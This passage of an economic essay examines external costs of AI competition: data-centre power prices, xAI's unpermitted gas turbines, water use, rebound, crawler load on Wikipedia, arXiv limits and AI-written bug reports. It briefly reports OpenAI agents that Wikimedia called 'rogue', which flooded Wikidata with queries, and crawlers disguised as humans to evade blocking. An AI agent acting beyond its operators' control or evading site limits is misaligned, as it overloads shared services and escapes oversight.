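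Capacity is also only part of the price of power. Wholesale costs in the region rose by $37 per megawatt-hour between the first seven months of 2025 and the same period of 2026. Utility Dive reports that data centres added $10.48 to the 2026 price through the capacity market, so this effect can explain at most about 28% of the rise. Data centres' demand probably also raised the price of electricity itself, which the monitor's figure excludes.

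### Higher bills and thinner reserves

Much of the extra money that other customers pay because of data centres is a transfer. In the example, the extra $800 goes to the owners of power stations, whose costs have not changed. Families with higher bills are worse off, but the owners gain that money, whereas the firms that slowed down a shared database destroyed value. A higher price can even be useful if it leads someone to build a power station.

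So far, it has led to little construction. The latest auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new and upgraded generation, in a region that bought about 138,000 megawatts. Developers of new gas plants waited an average of 7.4 years for a connection agreement, according to a study cited by Lahvis and colleagues, while a data centre can open within two or three years. The world's three main makers of large gas turbines have long waiting lists. Developers are also wary of investing because each auction fixes prices for only one year and PJM keeps changing the rules.

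The thinner reserve is an externality because any blackouts it causes may also affect customers who had nothing to do with the new demand. PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability standard, which allows for one day with shortages every ten years. PJM says the shortfall raises the risk of blackouts but doesn't necessarily mean they will happen.

The price of capacity barely discourages data centres. At $325 a day, a megawatt of capacity costs about $119,000 a year, roughly 1% of the revenue that Cleanview estimates it can bring in. Even a tripling of the price would matter little to an operator trying to open before its rivals, but households have no AI revenue to offset the increase.

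### Making large users pay

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, wants PJM to buy capacity for data centres in a separate auction. Data centres would then pay for the power stations they need without raising the price for other customers. In November 2026, the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until PJM had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

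PJM proposed an additional auction to fill the gap. It said the auction's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from costs that belong to others (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The monitor complained to FERC, the federal energy regulator, about connecting large users without enough capacity. FERC rejected the complaint on procedural grounds but said it raised "very important issues", RTO Insider reports.

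States and utilities have made more progress with special tariffs, which set different terms for large users. In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, a new data centre has to pay for at least 85% of the power it reserves, even if it uses less. Requests for connection then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Some companies had probably requested the same power in several places, or requested it for data centres they might not build, because asking had cost them little.

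A tariff like this stops a utility's other customers from paying for lines that a data centre never uses. It has less effect on the regional capacity price, because a data centre in Ohio can raise bills in New Jersey. New Jersey passed a law in 2026 to assign more of the costs to large users, but its rules can't bind users in other states.

Large users can also make electricity cheaper for others when there is spare capacity. Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that American states where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price rises since 2019, because the fixed costs of the grid were spread over more sales. Whether the fifth condition holds, that no price or rule corrects the harm, therefore depends on the place and time. Data centres do more harm that needs correcting in a region like PJM, where demand has grown faster than supply.

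### The Colossus turbines

If the grid can't supply a data centre soon enough, its owner can generate power on site by burning gas. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, did this for its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee. It began training models there in 2024 and at one point had about 35 gas turbines. It had no air permit for them until July 2025, when the county health department approved 15.

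The evidence on air quality near the first site is mixed. *Time* reported in August 2025 that University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, had found peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the data centre 79% higher than before it opened. Satellites measure the gas in the whole column of air, and peaks depend partly on the weather, so we can't infer from the 79% rise how much more people breathed in on an ordinary day. City-funded tests in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they didn't measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

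xAI put most of the turbines for Colossus 2, also in Memphis, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines did not need air permits because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. Drone images taken for *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) showed the plant still running in February 2026, in defiance of federal rules, according to the article.

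The number of turbines grew quickly. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026 over at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 megawatts. Emails from the regulator later showed that there were 59, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). By July the state had counted 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, enough to power more than 1.4 million homes. About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black.

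The NAACP estimates in its complaint that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports an allegation of more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The plant's growth could account for the difference, since 1,775 megawatts would emit about 6,100 tons at the rate in the complaint. These figures are all estimates of potential emissions rather than measurements.

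The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that losing the turbines would threaten national security, and the court refused on 19 October. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the government can end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether the company must pay penalties or install pollution controls. SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in 2026, has not commented publicly on the ruling.

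Southaven comes close to meeting all five conditions, though the fifth depends on the court. AI developers compete on the quality of their models and on how soon they can release them. The turbines let xAI train sooner, while its neighbours breathe the exhaust and live with the noise. The plant more than tripled its capacity within months. Rivals also build their own gas plants, though not always on the same terms. The OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, for example, has a state permit for its gas turbines.

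Fines alone may not deter companies. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. By Cleanview's lower estimate, 495 megawatts can bring in about $13.6 million a day in revenue. Profit would be lower, and a court could count violations differently, but a company might reasonably decide to open first and pay any fines later.

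A charge for the pollution would probably not close the plant either. Suppose each ton of nitrogen oxides did $20,000 of harm. A charge equal to the harm from the 1,700 tons would be $34 million a year, less than 1% of the potential revenue. But it would give the company a reason to clean the exhaust with the same chemistry that diesel cars use, which can remove up to about 90% of the nitrogen oxides. The neighbours would get most of the benefit of closing the plant, and the company could keep training its models.

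### Water in The Dalles

Most data centres use water to carry heat away, and many let some of it evaporate. The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people on the Columbia River in Oregon, has hosted Google data centres since 2006. The city gets its water from a mountain watershed and from wells. Oregon restricted pumping from the local aquifer in 1959 because wells had lowered its water level.

Google's data centres in the city used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, nearly three times as much as five years earlier and more than a quarter of the city's total supply, according to *The Oregonian*. That is about 1,090 acre-feet, roughly enough to irrigate 300 acres of a water-intensive crop such as alfalfa. It is a lot for a small city's water system but not for a farming region.

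The city sued to keep these figures from the newspaper, arguing that they were Google's trade secrets, and released them after a legal dispute of about 13 months. The irrigators and pumpers Ostrom studied could limit their use partly because they knew how much water everyone took. Farmers who share an aquifer with a data centre can't check whether it keeps to an agreement if its water use is confidential.

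In a 2021 deal with the city, Google agreed to pay about $28.5 million for improvements to the water system and to hand over groundwater rights that came with the site of an old aluminium smelter. The improvements included a way to store winter water underground for the summer. The deal made Google pay for much of the new capacity it needed, as a special tariff does on the grid, but it does not make extra gallons expensive.

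Competition between AI firms puts less pressure on water than on power, because operators can cool data centres without evaporating water. Microsoft announced a design in 2024 that recirculates cooling water, which saves more than 125 million litres a year at each data centre. Such designs tend to need somewhat more electricity, and generating electricity also uses water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them consumed about 12 times as much.

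The direct figure is about as much water as the whole country withdraws in 80 minutes. National totals therefore give little reason for alarm, but a basin already short of water may have none to spare for even one data centre. In the invented valley, Ash's pumping did harm because it lowered a particular water table, and a company does not raise that water table by restoring a wetland in another basin.

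### Carbon targets and emissions

Carbon dioxide spreads around the world, so no town can negotiate over it with a data centre's operator. Large technology companies have instead set voluntary emissions targets, but their environmental reports from 2025 showed total emissions moving away from those targets.

| Company | Target | Emissions in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Half the 2019 level by 2030 | 51% above 2019 |
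| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | 23% above 2020 |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | About a third above 2019 |

Microsoft's figure is for its financial year, which ended in June 2024. The companies also count different things, and Amazon's total includes its delivery vans, so the table can't show which of them runs the cleanest data centres. Microsoft named the growth of AI and cloud computing as a cause of its increase, but AI is not the only reason for the increases across the companies.

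Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, but the company reported 12% lower emissions from their energy. Companies can lower their reported emissions by buying clean power, even if their data centres still run on a local grid that burns gas at night. Such a purchase reduces pollution somewhere if it pays for a new wind farm, but changes little if it only gives the company credit for one that would have run anyway. Most of Google's remaining emissions come from its suppliers, including those that make its chips and build its data centres.

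A firm can keep a voluntary target despite competition if its customers or staff care about the target, or if meeting it costs little. Microsoft charges its own departments a fee for carbon, which works like a small tax. But a firm that delayed a data centre for two years to wait for clean power would lose about $20 million in revenue per megawatt, on Cleanview's lower figure, and some customers to its rivals. Where governments charge for carbon, as the European Union does at power stations, all competitors on the same grid face a similar cost, so none has to give up market share.

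### Efficiency and rebound

Competition has also made AI computing much more efficient, because a firm that falls behind on efficiency pays more for each answer. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, down from 33 times as much a year before. Better software, smaller models for easy questions and fuller use of each machine contributed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

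Total electricity use has still risen, because people use AI more. Suppose an AI service handles a million requests a day at 1 watt-hour each, for a total of 1 megawatt-hour. If energy per request falls to a tenth and the number of requests grows twentyfold, the service uses 20 million × 0.1 watt-hours, or 2 megawatt-hours a day, which is double the original amount.

Only part of that growth may be rebound, the extra use that efficiency itself causes. If the service would have grown eightfold anyway, inefficient machines would have used 8 megawatt-hours. Efficiency would have cut this to 0.8 on its own, but extra requests raised it to 2. Rebound has then cancelled 1.2 of the expected saving of 7.2 megawatt-hours, or about 17%, and efficiency has still saved 6. If requests would not have grown at all without cheaper answers, the same doubling of electricity use means that rebound has more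 than cancelled the saving. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described this outcome for coal in 1865.

Google's figures are close to those in the example. Its products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024 and 480 trillion a year later, about 50 times as many. If energy per token had fallen as fast as energy per median request, total energy use would have grown by half. This comparison is rough because the median doesn't reflect the energy used by the longest requests, and a typical request may now involve more tokens.

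Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence and found that rebound may cancel more than half of the savings from energy efficiency across whole economies. The rebound for AI could be above or below that average. In the earlier calculation, electricity costs equal only about a tenth of an AI data centre's revenue, so cheaper power alone should not change prices much. But a change that lets one chip answer ten times as many requests also saves money on chips and buildings, so it can lower prices far more.

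The shortage of grid connections makes efficiency more valuable to each firm without reducing total electricity use. If an operator can get only 100 megawatts, a more efficient chip lets it sell more answers from the same connection. The operator will therefore compete hard to use less energy per answer, but it will still use all 100 megawatts. If a regulator fixed the total for everyone, competition over efficiency would not harm the grid further.

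### Rivalry or demand

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's figures from October of that year, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, and companies would spend heavily on a useful product even with little rivalry. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that it expected to be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026, which suggests that customers wanted more than it could supply.

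Company leaders have also said that they would rather build too much than too little. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told investors in 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg said something similar in 2025 about the risk that Meta would waste a couple of hundred billion dollars. A firm with no rivals would lose less by waiting to see how much demand there was.

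To estimate roughly how much computing is due to rivalry, we can imagine one company serving every customer. It would still need machines to answer requests, but it would not have to train several similar models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training. Some of that $5 billion duplicated work at other companies. The rest improved products, and a monopolist would have paid for some of it too. A monopolist would probably also charge more, so people would use AI less, which means that some of the computing used to answer requests is also due to competition.

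Rivalry probably explains the timing of data centre construction better than its eventual scale. If demand keeps growing, most of the data centres would have been needed within a few years anyway. But much of the harm comes from building them before power stations and grid connections are ready. Waiting two years might have let xAI use the grid or a plant with full pollution controls.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of this kind of haste by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. They assume that firms gain a great deal from being the first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, and that a firm can't use the same resources for both speed and safety. In their model, as more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into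 speed, so the technology arrives sooner and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

In the model, firms may keep racing even if they expect to lose from it. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 40, and each loses 60 if there is a catastrophe, whether or not it raced. If one firm races alone, it wins the prize but has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning the prize, and the risk of a catastrophe rises to 60%.

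| | Expected result for each firm |
| --- | --- |
| Neither races | 0 |
| One races alone | +10 for the racer, −30 for the other |
| Both race | −16 each |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race, each ends up with −16 instead of 0. Both would therefore welcome a rule that stopped them from racing. Bueno de Mesquita sees this as one reason the heads of AI companies might sincerely call for regulation while spending billions on the race.

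The model is about catastrophes, so applying it to electricity and air takes an extra step. A firm that cuts corners on safety to save time may do the same with pollution controls. It has even less reason to limit pollution, because a catastrophe would hurt the firm too, while the exhaust from Southaven mostly hurts people who live nearby. In the model, rivals slow down if one firm makes a believable promise to be careful, partly because they all fear the same disaster. A promise to wait for clean power would not have that effect on a rival that the pollution doesn't harm.

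In the Chicago researchers' model, more resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because the firms have enough for both speed and safety. The researchers therefore do not conclude that governments should simply restrict computing. The model also supports the case for a publicly supported project that puts safety before speed. Fewer firms would not necessarily use less electricity, since better-funded firms might build even more.

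### Small advantages and large computing bills

Competition for advertising can lead firms to waste computing even when no historic prize is at stake. In *Darwinian markets and sub-optimal AI*, the computer scientist Dix argues that platforms funded by advertising can profit from algorithms that use far more computing for a small improvement. Advertisers choose the platform that gets them the most clicks for their money, so even a slight lead can win a lot of business. Dix compares this to the peacock's tail, which evolved because females preferred males with brighter tails than their rivals', even though a large tail makes it harder to escape predators.

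The argument depends on the algorithms being a small part of the platform's costs. Dix assumes that running the platform costs ten times as much as choosing the advertisements. Suppose running the platform costs $100 million, choosing the advertisements costs $10 million, and the platform earns $120 million. A new algorithm uses 50% more computing and makes the advertisements 10% more effective. Costs rise by $5 million and income by $12 million, so profit rises from $10 million to $17 million.

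Then the other platforms copy it. Advertisers have no more money to spend than before, so each platform's income falls back to $120 million and its profit to $5 million. None can safely go back to the old algorithm, because a platform whose advertisements were 10% less effective than the others' would earn about $109 million and lose money. The industry now uses 50% more computing for advertisements, and every platform makes less profit than it did with the old algorithm.

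Dix accepts that real markets soften this, since platforms reach different audiences and can adjust their prices. Better targeting may also help some buyers find things they want, which would make the extra computing less wasteful than in the example. The 10-to-1 ratio does not fit a company whose main product is AI. Computing is one of its largest costs, so it can't raise that cost by half for a 10% gain in income.

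The argument fits such a company's electricity better. A megawatt of AI computing costs about $1 million a year to power and, Cleanview estimates, brings in at least $10 million. If a method used 50% more electricity and raised revenue by 10%, it would cost an extra $0.5 million and bring in an extra $1 million, assuming the firm could get the power and needed no more chips. Competition can therefore favour a more wasteful method even when the firm pays the full price of its electricity.

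### Energy savings elsewhere

AI can also reduce energy use, both in data centres and elsewhere. In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind used machine learning to cut the electricity used for cooling in some of Google's data centres by 40%. Other systems spot faults on power lines, choose routes that burn less fuel and help factories run their machines more efficiently.

The IEA estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year in 2035, several times the 300 million to 500 million tonnes it expected from data centres. But that cut depends on factories, transport companies and building owners adopting the technology much faster than they were, and the agency saw no momentum that would ensure this, while companies are already building the data centres. Some uses of AI also add to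 emissions, such as helping oil companies produce more oil.

The savings do not require the largest models. DeepMind's cooling system ran years before today's chatbots existed, and many of the IEA's applications need only modest computing. A factory can use a small program to save fuel whether or not companies are racing to train the next Grok or Gemini. Competition helps most among factories, because they have to pay for fuel.

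## Commercial systems that pass costs to roads, websites, reviewers and the climate

Drivers pay for their own fuel and lose their own time in traffic, but none of them compensates other people for the delay their car causes. A route-planning app can therefore please each of its users and still make traffic worse. Programs that copy websites, AI tools for writing papers and bug reports, and software that helps oil companies pump more oil may similarly benefit their users while harming others. In each case, competition accounts only for the harm that a single company without rivals would not have caused.

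### Two roads and a navigation app

Suppose commuters can drive to town on either of two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers who use it. Since the short road is never slower, everyone takes it and needs 60 minutes. If a share x of drivers took the short road and the rest took the long one, the average time would be

60(1 − x) + 60x² minutes.

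The average is lowest when x is one half, so that half the drivers need 30 minutes and the others 60, for an average of 45. Pigou used a similar pair of roads in 1920 to argue for a tax on the crowded one. The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if the time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic, selfish driving makes the average trip at most a third longer than it could be, which is the increase in this example.

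If everyone used the same app, it could achieve the 45-minute average by sending each driver down the long road every other day. But suppose a rival app always sends its users down the short road. If a share s of drivers switch to it, the short road takes 30(1 + s) minutes, and drivers who stay with the first app average 45 + 15s minutes.

| Share using the rival app | Its users' time | Average for drivers who stay | Average for everyone |
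| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 10% | 33 | 46.5 | 45.2 |
| 50% | 45 | 52.5 | 48.8 |
| 90% | 57 | 58.5 | 57.2 |
| 100% | 60 | None left | 60 |

The rival's users always arrive sooner than drivers who stay with the first app, so people keep switching. Once more than half have switched, the rival's users are slower than they were before it appeared, but anyone who switched back alone would be even slower. The first app could try to protect the average by sending more of its own users down the long road. If 10% of drivers had switched, this would keep the overall average at 45 minutes, but the first app's users would need 46.7 minutes and the rival's only 30, so they would switch faster.

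*The Futility of Being Selfish* (2020) reports a similar pattern in simulations of networks where traffic had first been routed well. Drivers who then chose their own fastest routes could gain while they were few, but lost as their numbers grew.

This explains why competition could defeat a public-spirited app, but it doesn't show that competition created the problem. Drivers chose the short road before there were any apps, and a single app that gives each user the fastest route can produce the bad result on its own. In the model in *Integration of Information Patterns* (2017), traffic moved onto main city streets as more drivers used one app, until every route took equally long when about 17% of drivers used it.

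The market for navigation is also quite concentrated. Google Maps had more than 2 billion monthly users by 2022, according to *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023), and Google also owns Waze. Google could probably send users on routes that take a few minutes longer without losing most of them, but it has little reason to. Since 2021 it has recommended the most fuel-efficient route by default when that route takes about as long as the fastest one. This saves drivers money, so it requires little concern for the public good.

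### Side streets and road charges

Real drivers don't behave exactly like those in the example. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) cites a study that tracked cars by GPS and found that only about a third of drivers took the fastest available route. An app can help the others avoid jams, and this sometimes benefits everyone.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated traffic using real travel patterns and routes recommended by Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. When traffic was light, the apps reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they also reduced emissions if few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank as more did, and in some cases emissions were higher than without the apps. One reason is that an app tends to send many drivers to the same streets. The AI agents in Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment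 crowded together similarly.

The people who live on those streets may not use the app themselves. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists noise, pollution, danger outside schools, slower access to hospitals and the cost of repairing roads that planners designed for local traffic. It is hard to measure how much of this the apps cause, because traffic counters don't record which drivers are following one.

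Some towns have tried to close their streets. In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, barred non-residents from about 60 streets at rush hour, with fines of $200. A judge struck down the ban that August because the state had not approved it.

A road charge deals with the cause more directly. When half the drivers are on the short road, one more adds a total of 30 minutes to the others' trips. If drivers value their time at $20 an hour, the right charge is $10. Spending 30 minutes and $10 on the short road is then as good as spending 60 minutes on the long one. The whole benefit, an average of $5 per driver, goes to the town, so drivers gain nothing until the town spends the money. But competition between apps is no longer a problem, because an app that finds each driver the best trip, counting both time and charges, will lead drivers to split evenly.

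Stockholm tested a charge for driving into the city centre in the first half of 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 20%, rose when the trial ended, and fell again when the charge became permanent in 2007. New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025, and its transport authority counted about 11% fewer vehicles there over the first year. These charges reduce traffic, but they do little for side streets outside the zone.

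### Crawlers and the cost of unpopular pages

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. AI companies use crawlers to collect text for training and to look up fresh information for answers. Search engines use them too, and websites want those visits because search engines send readers back. However, according to the network company Cloudflare, in June 2025 Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each reader the company sent back, OpenAI's about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000.

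A crawler can cost Wikipedia more to serve than a human reader. People tend to read the same popular articles, so the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, keeps copies of them on servers around the world. Crawlers request everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, which only the main data centres can supply. Petrillo and Müller reported in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that bots made 35% of page views but accounted for 65% of the most expensive traffic. If both figures cover the same visits, a bot's page view causes about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. Wikimedia's bandwidth use had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots.

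Smaller sites have less spare capacity. Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that crawlers were causing dozens of short outages a week and that fighting them took 20% to 100% of a working week. In May 2024, a crawler downloaded 73 terabytes from Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, and this cost the site more than $5,000.

During an outage in May 2026, half of outside queries to Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, timed out, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), Wikimedia found that agents operated by OpenAI had sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service and may have contributed to the outage. Wikimedia called the agents "rogue" (Holt, *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, 2026). If nobody at OpenAI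 intended the traffic, the outage is better evidence of poor control over agents than of competition.

### Why companies crawl what they could download

Wikimedia staff wrote in April 2025 that technology companies were "racing to scrape websites". Their post appeared in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors. Companies in a race have a reason to ignore a site's limits on crawling, because obeying them can take a long time. For example, a crawler limited to one article per second would need over 80 days to copy the more than seven million articles in the English Wikipedia.

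But Wikimedia publishes complete copies of Wikipedia, which anyone can download for free in a few hours. A company in a hurry would do better to download one, which means that much of the crawling doesn't help the company doing it. Companies probably crawl anyway partly because the same crawler works on every website, while a programmer has to spend time on each special download. Petrillo and Müller add that new companies often don't understand the cost of their visits, and that several teams at a large company may unknowingly collect the same data.

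A single AI company would therefore still crawl Wikipedia, perhaps more than once. Competition adds to the load mainly because companies duplicate each other's crawling. If five companies each copy a site, the site serves five times as many pages as it would for one. They could share a copy, and the nonprofit Common Crawl already publishes a free archive of web pages, but a company that wants fresher or more complete data than its rivals will still send its own crawler.

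### Blocking crawlers and charging them

The oldest defence against crawlers is a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages a site does not want them to visit. Crawlers can ignore it, and Petrillo and Müller report that some do. Blocking crawlers outright can work well. In 2024, Read the Docs blocked the AI crawlers it could identify, and its daily traffic for downloaded files fell by about three-quarters.

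However, when a site blocks only the crawlers that identify themselves, companies that disguise theirs gain an advantage, just as Volkswagen did from laboratory testing. In May and June 2025, Wikipedia seemed to gain a large number of readers, many of them in Brazil. heise's *Wikipedia* reports that much of this traffic came from bots built to look human and evade detection.

Some sites instead make each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before showing a page. This delays a reader by a second or so but takes a lot of computing for a program that wants millions of pages. When the software project GNOME tried this in March 2025, only about 3% of the 81,000 requests it received in two and a half hours got through. The puzzle discourages heavy use as a fee would, but the site earns nothing and the visitor's computer wastes electricity.

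Wikimedia has tried to give crawlers a reason to identify themselves. In March 2026, about a third of the requests to its programming interfaces, which software uses to ask for data, came from unidentified users. *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) announced low limits for anonymous requests and higher ones for identified users. Wikimedia directs companies that need more to a paid service, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have signed up. *Mining the commons* objects that these deals come close to enclosure, the fencing-off of common land for private gain. The comparison seems too strong as long as people can still read and copy Wikipedia for free, since the companies mainly pay for fast and reliable delivery.

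Cloudflare began testing a system in July 2025 that lets a website charge AI crawlers for each visit. In principle, competition would then favour crawlers that waste fewer visits. Here too, though, a crawler can avoid the charge by disguising itself.

### The limit on papers

Expert attention can also run out. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteers check that each submission is genuine research and in the right category. Before AI, they rarely needed to limit how much anyone submitted, because papers took so long to write.

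Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. On 1 October 2026 the site temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Gault (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the site's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors were sending many poor papers, which could delay everyone else's for days or weeks.

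The competitors here are mostly people who use AI. Researchers compete for jobs, grants and reputation, and a long list of papers can help with all of them. Writing an extra paper now takes much less time, but a moderator may need as long as ever to check it. Even if a single company sold all AI writing tools, researchers would have the same reason to submit thin papers.

Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may still have kept out several thousand submissions. October is usually busier than September, but submissions rose by only 4% between the two months in 2026, compared with about 17% in 2024. A 17% rise in 2026 would have brought the total to about 47,000. However, one earlier year is too little to establish a seasonal pattern,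 and the total doesn't show whether the papers improved.

The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting, and a group of five could submit ten papers a month this way. Someone who produces papers alone with AI would first have to find willing co-authors, so the limit probably works best against the people it is meant to restrict.

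Avasthi (2026) objects that the site is letting its volunteers' available time set the pace of science, when AI helps good researchers get results faster too. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which discourages researchers from submitting a bad paper because it uses up a chance to submit a better one. Avasthi's objection leaves out this advantage. A limit based on an author's record might do the same while restricting productive researchers less, but moderators would have to spend time judging those records.

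### Bug reports at curl

The software project curl has had a similar problem and has tried more ways to deal with it. A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations in phones, cars and other devices. From 2019 the project paid rewards to people who found security flaws.

During 2025 the team received more and more AI-written reports of flaws, crashes and even code that did not exist. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies. According to LWN, a form asking whether people had used AI worked for three or four reports, until submitters stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The team stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

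The made-up reports had almost disappeared by spring, but the total number of reports did not fall. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports in April were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real security flaws, as high a share as before AI. Ending the rewards removed a reason to gamble on a false report, as a smaller prize should in a contest. But AI tools also improved, and the team changed how it received reports, so it is impossible to say how much the rewards had mattered.

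Accurate reports can take more work than false ones. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that assessing each one takes between hours and days. At one report a day, even four hours each would come to 28 hours a week. The same slides quote an example from the firm Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. A company that scans its own software pays for both the scan and the checking, while someone who scans curl pays only for the scan and leaves the checking to curl's maintainers.

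Contributing to free software can bring career benefits as well as money. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency" because recruiters look at them. A job seeker can now ask an AI system to choose some projects, find problems in them and write fixes, without ever using the software. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey which found that the largest projects suffer most from poor AI contributions and that their maintainers rank burnout as their main concern. Large projects may suffer more partly because a well-known project looks better on a CV, but they also have more code to examine.

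Unlike a thin paper, a correct security report is useful to other people. The version of curl released in October 2026 fixed 22 security flaws, including the first that the team had rated high severity since 2023. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects the suggestion to ignore reports involving AI, because the flaws are real and ignoring them would leave curl's users vulnerable. The flood of reports therefore partly benefits curl's users but burdens its maintainers, who could handle it if the companies that rely on curl paid for more maintainers.

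The curl team took no security reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly the team's best decision in a long while. None of the companies that use curl bought a support contract in response, though one would have covered them during the break. But a pause only postpones the work, and it helps more if senders check their reports first. GitHub and Microsoft did this in a trial that Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. AI tools flagged thousands of possible flaws in six free software projects, and the companies narrowed these to 99 checked reports before sending them.

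### Software that helps to pump more oil

Oil companies use AI to interpret underground surveys, choose where to drill, adjust pumps and predict when equipment will break. They want to produce more oil or lower the cost of each barrel. Burning the extra oil adds carbon dioxide to the air, and people around the world bear nearly all of the damage.

In February 2019, ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's cloud and data technology could generate billions of dollars over ten years in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, and help raise output by up to 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. The environmental group Greenpeace estimated in its 2020 report *Oil in the Cloud* that the contract could lead to over 3 million tonnes of emissions, equal to more than 20% of Microsoft's own yearly total.

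Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so 50,000 barrels a day would release 7.8 million tonnes a year. The true figure would be lower because ExxonMobil's forecast included natural gas as well as oil. More importantly, extra oil from one company slightly lowers the world price, which leads other producers to pump less. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus, who study energy policy, estimated in 2014 that each extra barrel from a new pipeline would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. At that rate, emissions would rise by at most 4.7 million tonnes a year. The 50,000 barrels were also only a forecast, and output records don't show how much oil was added by the software and how much by drilling more wells.

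Oil companies reply that AI also cuts waste. In its announcement, ExxonMobil cited faster detection and repair of methane leaks. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, said that AI had earned it $500 million in 2023 and avoided up to a million tonnes of carbon dioxide over two years. Half a million tonnes a year is a real saving, but burning about 3,200 extra barrels of oil a day would release as much. ADNOC plans to have capacity for 5 million barrels a day by 2027, so if AI increased production at that level by less than 0.1%, the extra oil would cancel the saving, unless other producers cut their output.

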